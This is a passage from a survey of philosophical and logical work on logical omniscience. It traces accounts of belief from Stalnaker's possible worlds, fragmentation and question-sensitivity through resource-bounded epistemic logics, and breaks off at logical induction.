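*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* uses a similar restriction but keeps ordinary possible worlds and adds a test of whether the agent grasps the topic. Neither approach obviously helps with reversals. "Oslo is north of Rome" and "Rome is south of Oslo" seem to have the same subject matter, so it is hard to see how someone could grasp the topic of one but not the other.

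## How can someone whose beliefs are a set of possible worlds miss a consequence?

Robert Stalnaker thought that people who seem to miss a consequence usually have the information already, but some don't know what a sentence expressing it means, and others can use it for one purpose but not another. If he is right, we can keep the standard definition of belief without impossible worlds. Most of his critics accept that such cases exist but deny that they explain all the consequences people miss.

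### Belief as a guide to action

Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) defends possible worlds with an account of belief that has a causal half and a practical half. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang, 2023) sets out the causal half. Under optimal conditions, a person is in the state of believing P only if P is true and P (or something that entails P) put her in that state. Roughly similarly, the needle of a working fuel gauge points to "empty" only when the tank is empty, and because it is empty. An empty tank also holds less than a litre, so the same needle position indicates that too. In general, a state that indicates P also indicates everything P entails.

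The practical half is that someone who believes p is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if p and her other beliefs were true. This also leads to closure. Suppose p entails q, and taking the train is better than driving in every world where q is true. Then the train is also better in every world where p is true. Anyone disposed to do what is best given p will take the train, just as she would if she believed q. If p and q are equivalent, they favour the same choices in every case, so the dispositions to act on them are the same.

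We can't avoid this result just by dropping closure from the definition of belief. Hoek points out in *Questions in Action* (2022) that if believing p means being generally disposed to act on p, people will still behave as if they believed all the consequences of their beliefs, and deduction will never change what anybody does.

Stalnaker therefore accepted closure under equivalence and, within any single state of belief, closure under entailment. On his view there is only one necessary proposition, the set of all worlds, and everyone who believes anything believes it. He also held that nobody believes an impossible proposition. He then had to explain why people seem so ignorant of logic and mathematics.

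### Not knowing what a sentence says

In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz describes someone walking about in a T-shirt who says he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He is confident that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature. He doesn't know which temperature "50 degrees Fahrenheit" refers to, so his ignorance is about words, although he reports it as ignorance about the weather.

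Stalnaker explained ignorance of mathematics in the same way. A person who doubts a theorem is unsure whether a certain string of symbols expresses the necessary proposition. The string could have meant something else, so there are possible worlds where it expresses a falsehood, and she hasn't ruled all of them out. Philosophers call this the metalinguistic reply, because it treats her ignorance as ignorance about language.

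In *Stalnaker's theory of belief ascriptions*, Speaks (2007) objects that people often do know what the sentence means. Suppose someone understands the sentence that states Fermat's Last Theorem but has no opinion on whether it is true. She believes that the sentence means what it does. Because the theorem is a necessary truth, the sentence is true in every world where it has that meaning. By closure, she therefore believes that the sentence is true, but the metalinguistic reply was supposed to explain how she could lack that belief.

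Stalnaker could answer that she doesn't, in the relevant sense, know what the sentence means. Anyone can report that a sentence "P" means that P without knowing in which worlds it is true. But he had already discussed a version of the objection for which this answer isn't enough, and he credited forms of it to Lawrence Powers, Saul Kripke and Hartry Field. In that version, a logic student knows that each axiom of some system expresses a truth and that the rules of inference lead only from truths to truths. These are facts about sentences, and together they entail that every theorem of the system expresses a truth. By closure, she should know this about each theorem, including those nobody has proved yet.

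Some failures also don't seem to involve words. In Schwarz's example, a poor chess player makes a move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two. If a friend took him through the possible replies, he would already know that each of those moves was available. Bjerring and Tang report a harder case from Field. One person believes she can trisect an angle of 60 degrees with a ruler and compass, and another believes a certain map needs more than four colours. Neither belief can be true, so both have the same content, the empty set of worlds. But the first person reaches for a compass and the second for coloured pencils. Field doubted that their attitudes to sentences could explain this difference.

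### Several bodies of belief

Stalnaker's second reply was that a person can be in more than one belief state at once, and she doesn't have to be wavering between them. Different states explain what she does in different situations. Each state is a set of possible worlds, so each is consistent and closed under entailment. She believes whatever at least one of them supports.

This fragmentation kept an agent from concluding that Maria is in Lyon. It also helps explain how the logic student can miss a consequence, since the student may have some axioms in one fragment and the rest in another.

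Fragments can also contradict each other and still explain what someone does. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) adapt an example from David Lewis. Andy acts as though Charing Cross Road runs east to west when he walks to Leicester Square, but north to south when he comes by train. No world fits both, so a single set of worlds can't represent all his beliefs. With two sets, we can explain his route on each kind of journey.

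It is still unclear how to tell where one fragment ends and another begins. Stalnaker's remarks about kinds of situation and kinds of action suggest that this depends on what the person is trying to do with the information, and his 1991 paper, "The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I", gives reasons to think so.

### Stored sentences and the factors of 1591

The 1991 paper argues against an account of belief on which logical omniscience seems to be no problem. On this account, believing something means having a sentence that says it stored in the right part of one's mind, and people miss consequences because they haven't stored them.

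Stalnaker objected to treating beliefs as stored sentences. A sentence could be stored where no search would ever find it, so it would never affect what the person said or did. People also believe many things they have never put into words. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal's *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief* gives the example of a driver who swerves to avoid a moose. She believes that the moose is larger than a golf ball, though she has surely never formulated the thought. If we include such beliefs by adding everything that follows from her stored sentences, she is logically omniscient again.

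Accessible belief is the information a person can use when she needs it, and it falls between what she has stored and what follows from it. It doesn't matter whether she looks the information up or works it out on the spot. Elga and Rayo illustrate this with an analogy from Rohit Parikh. A customer who wants a book quickly doesn't care whether the seller has it in a warehouse or prints it when she orders.

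To examine accessibility, Stalnaker considered a machine that answers questions from the information it holds. The machine may need a second for one answer, an hour for another and a thousand years for a third, so accessibility comes in degrees. Saying that the machine believes whatever it would confirm if asked ignores these differences, and any time limit for separating accessible from inaccessible information would be arbitrary.

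Accessibility also depends on the question. Few people can say straight away what the prime factors of 1591 are. The obvious method is to try the primes in order, and that takes twelve divisions, because 37 is the twelfth prime. But if someone asks whether the factors are 43 and 37, one multiplication is enough to see that their product is 1591. The same fact answers both questions. So if we ask whether a person "has" this fact, without mentioning a question, there may be no good answer. (The method matters too. Anybody who happens to notice that 1591 is 40² − 3² can write down 43 × 37 at once.)

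People also use information for things other than answering questions. Stalnaker imagined a good but inarticulate chess player who uses information about the position to choose her moves but can't produce it when someone asks. Elga and Rayo mention that to turn a bicycle right, one usually begins by steering left. Competent cyclists do this every day, but most of them will say that they begin by steering right.

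The example of the chess player made Stalnaker doubt that one could build a theory of belief on questions. In a passage Hoek quotes, Stalnaker writes that he wants an account that covers all kinds of agents, not just expert systems and "people who staff information booths".

A simpler machine of Stalnaker's, which *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* discusses in detail, shows how information can be present without being accessible. The machine receives two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Their states together determine whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine can't yet respond to that fact. Adding a third component that compares the first two would let the machine respond differently to even and odd sums, without giving it any new information about the numbers.

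### Tables of what is available when

Elga and Rayo use these observations to develop a way of describing a mind. They begin with a hacker in the early 1980s who has a phone number and wants the name that goes with it. He would pay well for a reverse phone book, which has the same entries as the ordinary book but lists them by number. With the ordinary book, he might have to read hundreds of pages to find the name.

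Human memory can also work like this. Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't come up with her name. Elga and Rayo describe him with an access table. Each row pairs an elicitation condition, a type of situation where he has to choose what to do or say, with the information available to him in it.

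| Elicitation condition | Information available to Jack |
|---|---|
| He has the name and needs the apartment | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
| He has the apartment and needs the name | Nothing relevant |

A description of Jack has to relate his information to conditions somewhere. If we say simply that he believes Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, we should expect him to answer both questions, and if we say that he doesn't, we should expect him to answer neither. We might say that he acquires the belief when he hears her name, but then something already in his mind has to explain why the answer comes so easily. If that something is a memory, we have to add which questions allow him to recall it, which again relates his information to conditions. This argument doesn't show, however, that conditions have to be part of what we mean by "belief".

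The tables are also more informative than a statement that someone is confused. Suppose a witness confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but, with equal confidence, helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. A second witness does the opposite. Both are confused about whether the culprit had a beard, and each could be said to believe both that he did and that he didn't. Only a description that mentions the tasks distinguishes them.

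Elga and Rayo think it is appropriate to say that a person believes something if her table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily expect from someone with that belief. They don't say that she believes whatever appears in some row of the table, which would match Stalnaker's rule that one fragment is enough. On their view, whether Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H depends on how much behaviour is enough, and they offer no formula for that.

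### What a train of thought achieves

People get stuck halfway through long proofs even with every axiom in mind. If all of a student's information is in a few large fragments, it is hard to say what she gains from working through such a proof. Deduction would consist of bringing fragments together, so she would know every theorem once all her axioms and rules were in one fragment.

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, try to explain the individual steps. They use degrees of confidence, and want a theory on which rational people recognise obvious entailments but needn't recognise difficult ones. This is impossible if each person has a single assignment of confidence. Suppose A obviously entails B, B obviously entails C, and so on up to Z. A person who respects each of these entailments has to be at least as confident of B as of A, at least as confident of C as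 of B, and so on. She therefore has to be at least as confident of Z as of A, however hard it is to see that A entails Z.

Their solution is to give each row of the access table its own assignment of probabilities. A person has to respect an obvious entailment only in situations where she is attending to the sentences involved. All the obvious entailments are somewhere in her table, so she is logically competent, but no single row has to contain them all. They understand Frege before Russell's letter in the same way. He knew how his system worked, but he had access to the fatal instance of his axiom only when it was in front of him.

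They illustrate reasoning with a bet. Professor Moriarty arranges for somebody to offer John Watson £100 if a complicated sentence is true, at a price of £5. Let S be "it is sunny" and W "it is windy". The sentence is:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

At first Watson thinks the sentence may well be true. If he gave it one chance in ten, the bet would be worth £10 to him on average, and he should take it. But he decides to think first. He notices that "(S and not W) or S" is true exactly when S is, and then that "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when W is. Once he notices each equivalence, he can use it throughout his table. The sentence reduces to the claim that it is sunny, that it is windy, and that it is not both, so he gives it probability 0 and turns down the bet.

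Deduction leads to a different choice here, as Stalnaker's critics rightly demanded. Elga and Rayo also treat thinking as something Watson can choose to do, so he can weigh the effort against the £5 he could lose.

A contradiction is true in no possible world, so Elga and Rayo represent Watson's early uncertainty using worlds where words such as "and" and "or" don't follow their usual truth tables. Watson rules these worlds out bit by bit. Jago's objection to Cresswell could also be raised here, that anyone who knows what "and" means could rule such worlds out. Elga and Rayo can answer that Watson knows what "and" means, but that this knowledge is spread over many rows and he applies it to particular sentences when he attends to them. This seems a fair answer to Jago, though it leaves open whether the rows can be small enough.

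### Omniscience inside a fragment

Bjerring and Tang argue that dividing a person's beliefs into fragments can't explain every missed consequence. Stalnaker treats each fragment as a set of possible worlds, so if a person believes the premises of an argument and the rules she needs within one fragment, she also believes the conclusion in that fragment, however long the derivation. They call this local omniscience.

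The same problem arises for Elga and Rayo, as the article on representation processing explains. Suppose that in some situation a person can see that one formula entails a second and that the second entails a third. Her probabilities for that situation are coherent, so she also has the information that the first entails the third. If she acts on what is available to her, she should be able to say so. But competent people sometimes fail to combine two steps even when they can see both.

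One could divide her mind further, so that no fragment contains enough to derive anything hard. Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, considers it ad hoc to explain every failure this way. A chess player remembers the rules and the position while she looks for a move. She has everything she needs for that one task and still can't see the winning line.

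Schwarz also points out that people can often put two or three facts together and act on the result, but not seven or eight. He says that the fragmentation models he knows of don't account for this. One could build a model that does by treating every set of three facts, out of eight, as a fragment. The person would then have 56 fragments, and could combine any three facts but never all eight. However, we chose these fragments because we already knew that she can handle only three facts at a time, so that limit explains her behaviour and the fragments add nothing to the explanation.

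The article on representation processing proposes looking instead at how a mind handles its representations. It describes a device with one component for each of two formulas and a third that computes whether the first formula entails the second. The third component may succeed with an easy pair and fail with a hard one, so the device could detect that A entails B and that B entails C but miss that A entails C. An inadequate procedure is enough to explain this failure, without separate belief states.

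Elga and Rayo deliberately say nothing about such mechanisms, because they want to be able to say that two creatures have the same information available in the same situation even if their minds work quite differently. But without mechanisms, a table could become a long list of things a person does, each labelled "information". They acknowledge this danger and ask for rows narrow enough to capture as much of the person's rational behaviour as possible and broad enough to describe it systematically.

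This is a reasonable test, and some tables pass it. Jack's first row covers his answer about Beatrice Ogden and also predicts that he can deliver a letter addressed to her. His second row predicts that he won't be able to greet her by name through her door. But Kipper and colleagues point out that someone may recall a number when he sees it among several options but not when he has to fill in a blank, or may forget it under stress or when loud music is playing. If every such difference needs its own row, the table only records what we have already seen.

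### Beliefs as answers to questions

Hoek also argues that if Mary thinks eating beans every day will keep her healthy, this explains why she eats them every day. But if beliefs affect behaviour only under conditions that have nothing in principle to do with their content, we should expect her to eat beans only when those conditions happen to hold. We also couldn't infer from someone calmly drinking his tea that he doesn't believe it is poisoned.

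Hoek therefore makes the condition part of the belief. Juliet comes home to a note that somebody called. Only the last four digits of the number, 6300, are legible, and she recognises them as Romeo's. Later, in a phone booth, she can't remember how his number ends. On Hoek's account, she has an answer to "Whose number ends in 6300?" but not to "What are the last four digits of Romeo's number?", even though the same fact would answer both. She acts on her belief consistently, whenever she faces the question it answers.

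*Belief As Question-Sensitive* (Yalcin 2018) had already treated belief as relative to a question. A question divides the possible worlds into cells, one for each complete answer. In the example with eight worlds, "Did Maria take the train?" puts worlds 1 to 4 in one cell and worlds 5 to 8 in the other. "Maria is in Lyon" is true in worlds 1, 2, 5 and 6, which is half of each cell. It is not even a partial answer to the question, so nobody can believe it relative to that question. Someone who divides the possibilities coarsely will miss many consequences, and according to Yalcin people do this because a finer division takes more resources to represent.

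Stalnaker doubted in 1991 that this idea could extend from answering questions to acting in general. Hoek replies that every choice raises a question. Suppose somebody is choosing a wine to go with dinner. How well each bottle works depends on whether dinner is chicken, beef or herring, so the choice raises the question of what is for dinner. More exactly, a choice raises a question if any complete answer to the question would settle how each option turns out. A person who believes an answer will avoid the options that would be worse if that answer were true, but only in choices that raise the question.

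Hoek can then explain how deduction is useful even though it adds no information. He uses an example from Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who reported that students in Arizona gave a median estimate of 200 murders a year for Detroit, while another group gave 100 for all of Michigan. The students asked about Michigan presumably had some idea about Detroit, which is in Michigan, but that idea didn't answer the question they were asked. If one of them had thought of Detroit and deduced that Michigan must have at least as many murders, she would have given a different estimate.

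Stalnaker's chess player is still awkward for Hoek, and so is a patient with brain damage whom Elga and Rayo describe. She can't turn a card to match the angle of a slot in front of her, but she angles it correctly straight away when she has to put it through the slot. Success at either task depends on the slot's angle, so both seem to involve the same question, yet she succeeds at only one. Hoek could say that visual signals guide her hand and that no belief is involved. Elga and Rayo give the two tasks separate rows.

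### The closure that remains

An agent of the kind Hoek describes doesn't believe everything that follows from her beliefs, but she does believe every part of them. If she has an answer to "What date is it?", she also has an answer to "What month is it?", because each possible date determines the month. This seems right for dates, but Kipper and colleagues give a case where the same kind of closure seems wrong.

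Chip believes that the security code on his debit card is 107. Relative to the question "What is the code?", each possible code has its own cell. "The code is prime" is true in the cells for prime numbers and false in the others, so it is a partial answer to the same question. It follows from Chip's answer, since 107 is prime. So on both Yalcin's and Hoek's accounts, Chip believes, relative to that question, that his code is prime. But he may not believe this, even if he knows what a prime number is and is wondering whether 107 is one.

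The question "Is 107 prime?" is a worse problem for these accounts, because the answer is yes in every possible world. The question therefore has only one cell, and anyone with any belief relative to it believes that 107 is prime. The accounts also can't distinguish equivalent questions. "Is the code one of 101, 103, 107 and so on?", with all the three-digit primes listed, divides the worlds in the same way as "Is the code a three-digit prime?", so nobody can have an answer to one and not to the other. Yalcin grants that closure under the consequences visible from a question may be too strong, though for a different reason. Kipper (2024) argues in *Idle Questions* that Hoek's link between belief and action is too rigid.

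The number of possibilities a person has to distinguish is also a poor guide to how hard a question is. Kipper and colleagues estimate that it takes about 133 bits to specify a chess position, yet a player can take in the position by looking at the board. Whether there is a forced checkmate is a yes-or-no question, so the answer takes only one bit, but a player may run out of time before finding it, even if she knows a method that would settle it.

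One proposal defines belief by the procedures a person uses. On this view, a person believes something when they are disposed, in the circumstances normal for that belief, to use a procedure that gets them to act on the information in time. Two equivalent beliefs can differ because different circumstances are normal for them. For example, someone may have a quick way to find 107 on a list of numbers but no quick way to test whether a number is prime. The proposal also explains why beliefs tend to come in groups. To check whether 294 is divisible by 6, most people first check whether it is divisible by 2, so they come to believe both. Someone who has memorised the multiples of 6 may believe only that it is divisible by 6.

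This removes the unwanted closure but makes the account too flexible. Context determines which circumstances count as normal for a belief, and with enough freedom in choosing them we can separate almost any two beliefs. Unrestricted impossible worlds had the same fault. To predict which consequences a person will miss, we need to know which procedures she uses and how long they take.

Soysal combines a computational model of this kind with Stalnaker's metalinguistic reply and gives up fragmentation. Schwarz thinks the problem is retrieving information in the format a task requires from a store that holds it in many formats. He would like a model of this retrieval that doesn't depend on the details of how a particular mind works, but he isn't sure one exists.

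## How do resource-bounded logics describe an agent that draws only some consequences?

In the early 1980s, AI researchers were building programs that stored sentences in a database and used rules to draw conclusions from them. Such programs run out of time before drawing every consequence of their database, so a logic in which they believe all of those consequences predicts their behavior poorly. Logicians responded with resource-bounded logics, in which limits on steps, time, memory, awareness or available rules restrict the consequences an agent draws.

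We can apply all of these logics to the same small example. An agent has stored ten sentences: p1, "if p1 then p2", "if p2 then p3", and so on up to "if p9 then p10". It uses modus ponens, the rule that leads from p and "if p then q" to q, and it can apply the rule three times before it has to answer. It therefore reaches p2, p3 and p4 but not p5, although p5 takes only one more application of the same rule. A logic of limited belief should at least be able to describe this agent, and preferably also explain why the agent stops at p4.

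### Explicit and implicit belief

Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, separated an agent's explicit beliefs, which she actually holds, from her implicit beliefs, which are everything that follows from them. Implicit beliefs obey the standard logic, so our agent implicitly believes p10. For explicit belief, Levesque replaced possible worlds with situations. A situation can support a sentence's truth, its falsity, both, or neither. An agent explicitly believes a sentence if every situation she leaves open supports its truth.

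As with Jago's paraconsistent worlds, a situation can support p1 and "if p1 then p2" (read as "not p1, or p2") without supporting p2. The agent can therefore explicitly believe the ten sentences without explicitly believing even p2, the first conclusion in the chain.

Explicit belief still has consequences, and they are easy to check for sentences like these. Each of the ten is either p1 or an "or" sentence with two parts. The agent has to believe a further sentence, whether a single one or several joined by "or", only if it contains all the parts of a sentence she already believes. "p1, or pigs can fly" passes this test because it contains p1, while "p2" fails. The check is fast, which suits Levesque's aim of a logic that computers could use.

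A weaker logic gives an odd description of a reasoner, because the agent can fail to apply modus ponens but can't fail to infer "p1, or pigs can fly" from p1. The agent also draws every consequence that the weaker logic allows, however many there are. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* (2019), object that this approach treats a program that generates classical proofs as a perfect reasoner in some other logic, when its reasoning is entirely classical and it misses consequences only because its computing resources are limited.

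### Belief as information plus awareness

*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) extended Levesque's logic to several agents and to beliefs about beliefs. It also proposed a logic in which an agent has to be aware of a concept before she can have beliefs about it. In the version set out in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007), each agent has a set of sentences she is aware of. She implicitly believes a sentence if it is true in every world she hasn't ruled out, and explicitly believes it if it also belongs to this set.

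To describe our agent, we put the ten stored sentences in its awareness set and add p2, p3 and p4. It then explicitly believes these thirteen sentences and no others. But we could also have added p7 and p10 and left out p2. The definition puts no conditions on the awareness set, so we had to know where the agent stops drawing consequences before we could write down the set.

Halpern and Pucella restate a theorem that, for any finite list of sentences, there is a model in which an agent is aware of and explicitly believes exactly those sentences. In the proof, the agent has ruled out every world, so it implicitly believes everything, including contradictions. Its awareness set alone therefore determines what it explicitly believes. The same theorem holds for models with impossible worlds, models that list an agent's beliefs, and models that use an algorithm to determine them.

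Awareness models and impossible-worlds models differ when the agent must leave at least one genuine possible world open. Under this requirement, only the awareness model lets an agent believe that she believes p without believing p, because she can be aware of the sentence "I believe p" but not of p itself. In both models, her explicit beliefs can't include both p and not-p, because no possible world makes both true.

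We can make awareness less arbitrary by tying it to vocabulary. Lorini and Song (2022), in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, compute an agent's awareness from her stored beliefs instead of stipulating it. In the simplest version of this idea, she is aware of a sentence if every atomic sentence in it occurs in those beliefs. This works well for concepts a person lacks. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* adapts an example of Stalnaker's in which William III of England could have had opinions about whether England could avoid a war with France, but not about whether it could avoid a nuclear war. He had never heard of nuclear weapons and could not have learned of them by deduction.

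Our agent's stored sentences, however, contain p1 to p10, so on the vocabulary version the agent is aware of all of them and explicitly believes p10. Lacking a concept is a different limit from running out of time. The full version of Fagin and Halpern's *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988) stresses that logical omniscience has several sources.

Another of their logics, for local reasoning, treats an agent as a society of minds, each with its own cluster of beliefs, much as in fragmentation. Suppose one cluster contains p1 and the first three conditionals, and another contains the other six. The agent then believes p4, from the first cluster, but not p5. This is the right answer, but we got it by choosing which conditionals to put in each cluster.

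### A store of sentences and some rules

Konolige (1983), in *A Deductive Model of Belief*, based his model on AI programs. An agent has a base of stored sentences and a set of inference rules, and it believes whatever it can derive from the base with those rules. If the rules are incomplete, the agent can't derive some logical consequences and so doesn't believe them. Konolige developed the model in his 1984 Stanford thesis and a 1986 book.

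This approach handles some failures well. An agent that has stored "Oslo is north of Rome" but has no rule for inferring "B is south of A" from "A is north of B" will not believe that Rome is south of Oslo. We get this result without adding an impossible world. The model also implies that the agent will miss the converse for every other pair of cities, which we can check.

The model doesn't handle our example so well, because it puts no limit on how often an agent may use a rule it has. If modus ponens is among the agent's rules, the agent believes everything up to p10, and if it isn't, the agent doesn't even believe p2. We could label each sentence with the number of steps used to derive it, and let modus ponens apply only when the result would have a label of at most three. Then the agent stops at p4, which has the label 3. But if the agent stores p4 as an ordinary belief with the label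 0, it can go on to p7 when it comes back to it later.

We can't conclude that our agent *doesn't* believe p5 just because it has the ten sentences and a budget of three steps, since somebody may have told it p5 directly. We also need to know that it has no other information. The revised version of Konolige's thesis, *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, includes a theory that derives an agent's ignorance from limits on the information available to it.

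### The collapse argument

The collapse argument shows that ordinary people can't believe all the obvious consequences of their beliefs without believing every consequence, although it seems natural to say that they believe only the obvious ones.

Suppose an agent stores ten sentences, p1 and the nine conditionals from "if p1 then p2" to "if p9 then p10", and believes whatever follows from her beliefs by one application of modus ponens. She believes p2, so she also believes p3, and so on up to p10. If the chain were long enough, she would believe p1000. Allowing three steps at a time gives the same result, because she would believe p4, then p7, and then p10. A budget of three steps stops at p4 only if we count from the ten stored sentences and don't let p4 become a new starting point.

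Bjerring's impossibility result applies this argument to impossible worlds. To represent someone who notices obvious things but isn't omniscient, we would like every impossible world to contain all the easy consequences of what is true there, and some impossible world to lack a hard one. No world can satisfy both requirements. Suppose a proof leads from some premises to q through a series of easy steps q1, q2 and so on. A world that contains the premises and is closed under easy steps contains q1, therefore q2, and eventually q. The argument only requires that hard proofs consist of easy steps, which is plausible for standard rules such as modus ponens.

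Anyone who misses a consequence that can be reached by easy steps must also miss an easy one, because somewhere along the proof there is a step whose premises she believes and whose conclusion she doesn't. As Bjerring and Skipper point out, this argument doesn't depend on a worlds-based theory of belief or on any other. Elga and Rayo's chain of obvious entailments from A to Z is its counterpart for degrees of confidence.

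Jago calls these gaps epistemic oversights. He accepts that they exist but finds them bizarre, since a person who misses something trivial seems irrational. He proposes that it is never determinate which oversights a person has, so we can never rationally say that she fails to believe a particular trivial consequence. This resembles a common view of heaps of sand, on which removing grains eventually destroys the heap but no particular grain makes the difference.

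That may suit people, whose limits are vague. It is less convincing for the agent with a budget of three steps, because we know exactly where its oversight is. The agent has p4 and "if p4 then p5" but not p5, and this isn't irrational, because we stopped it before it could take that step.

### Believing something after a few more steps

The remaining option is to require only that people can easily come to believe the obvious consequences, not that they already believe them. Duc, in *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents* (1997), argued that the axioms of epistemic logic have the wrong form, because under them an agent who knows the premises of a valid inference already knows its conclusion. He proposed that such an agent will know the conclusion if she thinks hard enough.

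Duc first considered naming each step. Someone who knows "A and (if A then B)" will know "A and B" after splitting the conjunction, applying modus ponens and joining the results. He gave this up partly because the choice of basic steps is arbitrary, since we can axiomatize the same logic with many different rules, and partly because the resulting system would be unwieldy. He used a single operator instead, ⟨F⟩, which means "after some course of thought". His version of closure under believed implication, for knowledge, is:

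(K*p* and K(if *p* then *q*)) → ⟨F⟩K*q*

In Duc's system, an agent who knows the ten sentences doesn't have to know p2. His theorems guarantee only that she knows p2 after some course of thought, which seems right. But they guarantee the same about p10, and would guarantee it about a conclusion a billion steps away, since a course of thought can have any finite length. His logic avoids both omniscience and what he calls logical ignorance, but it can't express a limit on how much reasoning an agent can do.

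Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, similarly argued that many earlier logics fail because they don't properly separate knowledge from reasoning. His later paper with Bjerring, published under the name Mattias Skipper, adds the missing count of reasoning steps. Bjerring and Skipper write B*p* for "the agent believes *p*" and ⟨n⟩B*p* for "the agent believes *p* after some n steps of reasoning". Each step is one application of a rule from a fixed set.

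The definition uses impossible worlds that obey no laws at all. A world can be extended by adding sentences that follow, within n steps, from those already true in it. ⟨n⟩B*p* is true if we can extend every impossible world the agent leaves open, within n steps, to one where *p* is true, and if *p* is already true in every possible world she leaves open. (Possible worlds need no extending, because they already contain all their consequences.)

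Suppose our agent leaves open a single impossible world, where exactly the ten sentences are true. Then Bp2 is false, because p2 isn't true in that world yet. ⟨1⟩Bp2 is true, and so is ⟨3⟩Bp4. ⟨3⟩Bp5 is false and ⟨4⟩Bp5 is true. This is the description we wanted. (Bjerring and Skipper write in a footnote that ⟨n⟩B*q* is false whenever *q* takes more than n steps to derive from something the agent believes. That holds only if she has no shorter route to *q*, the same proviso that came up with Konolige.)

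Their main theorem gives an upper limit on the steps an agent needs to draw a conclusion from beliefs she can reach. If she can believe *p* after one step and "if *p* then *q*" after two, she can believe *q* after at most 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps. Our agent can reach p4 in three steps and p3 in two. If it also has a rule for joining sentences, then by the theorem it can reach "p3 and p4" in at most 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 steps. It needs only four, because it passes p3 on the way to p4.

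Because steps add up, the collapse argument no longer works. From ⟨3⟩Bp4 we can conclude that the agent could reach p7 after three more steps, but that is ⟨6⟩Bp7, not ⟨3⟩Bp7. The model also implies that a test's result can depend on which questions were asked earlier. If we give our agent three steps per question, it can't answer when asked about p10 straight away, but it can answer about p4, then p7, then p10, provided it keeps what it has derived. Similarly, people can often follow a proof line by line even if they could never have found it themselves.

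But the model describes only an ability. ⟨3⟩Bp4 means that some three steps lead to p4, not that the agent will choose those three. Suppose its rules are modus ponens and the rule for joining two sentences with "and". From ten sentences it can form 100 conjunctions in one step, including those that join a sentence to itself, and it can apply modus ponens in one way. Only one of these 101 first steps leads to p2. Thomason makes a similar point about cryptography. A procedure that picks two primes at random "can" factor the product of two huge primes in one step, but no one would call the code insecure for that reason.

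The gap also matters for explaining action. Bjerring and Skipper describe someone who sees heavy snow outside and believes that she should wear her winter jacket if it snows heavily. They explain why she puts it on by saying she can infer that she should. But someone who could make this inference and didn't would leave the jacket at home, and ⟨1⟩B would be true of her too. To predict what she does, we need to know which inferences she actually makes.

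Some inference steps are also harder than others. Bjerring and Skipper leave the rules and the number n open, since what is trivial for a logician may not be for a first-year student. An agent with a single rule that combines two applications of modus ponens would reach p7 in three steps. Solaki's *The Effort of Reasoning* (2022) draws on experiments with people and represents different inference steps and the cognitive effort each takes. *The Logic of Fast and Slow Thinking*, by Solaki, Berto and Smets, also treats slow, stepwise reasoning as requiring effort, but lets agents take in new information quickly in light of what they already believe.

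The predictions can change a lot when inference rules use different amounts of the resource. People find modus tollens, which leads from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p", harder than modus ponens. Suppose modus tollens uses two units and modus ponens one. With three units, an agent that starts from p1 reaches p4, three links along the chain. If it starts from "not p10" instead, it reaches only "not p9".

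### A test based on feasible proofs

In *Logical Omniscience as Infeasibility* (2014), Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets propose a test for logics of knowledge based on how effort grows with the size of the problem, rather than on a chosen number of steps. An agent is *not* logically omniscient if, whenever the logic implies that she knows F, she could feasibly find a proof of F. As usual in computer science, "feasibly" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, which here is the statement that she knows F.

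The standard logic fails this test if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true. Under this logic, the agent knows every tautology, and the statement "the agent knows F" is hardly longer than F itself. But the conjecture implies that in any proof system, some tautologies have only enormously long proofs, which nobody could feasibly find.

Justification logics can pass this test. In these logics, a statement that an agent knows F also gives her reason t, which records how she came to know F. A reason for p10 would include her reasons for p1 and for each of the nine conditionals. Since a long proof needs a long reason, the length of the whole statement already reflects the work of deriving F, and she can recover the proof from the statement.

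This is a good test for whether a logic attributes superhuman powers to agents. It doesn't tell us where our agent stops, because nine applications of modus ponens are feasible by any standard, so an agent that knows p10 passes, as does one that stops at p4. An agent can also miss a consequence and still fail the test. It could know every tautology, fail to infer "B is south of A" from "A is north of B", and still be logically omniscient in Artemov and Kuznets's sense.

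### Logical induction

Degrees of belief make it harder to tell when an agent has missed a consequence, because low confidence in a distant consequence may just reflect doubts about the premises. Suppose an agent is 95 per cent confident of each of the ten sentences. Each then has a 5 per cent chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 50 per cent. A coherent agent could therefore be only 50 per cent confident of p10.

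Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, in *Logical Induction* (2016), asked how an agent with limited time should assign probabilities to sentences it hasn't yet proved or refuted. They imagined a market in which the agent sets a price between 0 and 1 every day for each sentence it considers, and a share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. The price is the agent's degree of belief. Meanwhile, a separate process keeps proving theorems.

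Suppose that on some day shares in p1 and "if p1 then p2" cost 0.9 each, but a share in p2 costs only 0.1. A trader can sell one share in each of the first two and buy one in p2, which brings in 1.7. Whatever turns out to be true, she later pays out at most 1 on balance, so she makes at least 0.7. If the agent kept making this mistake, she could keep profiting from it.

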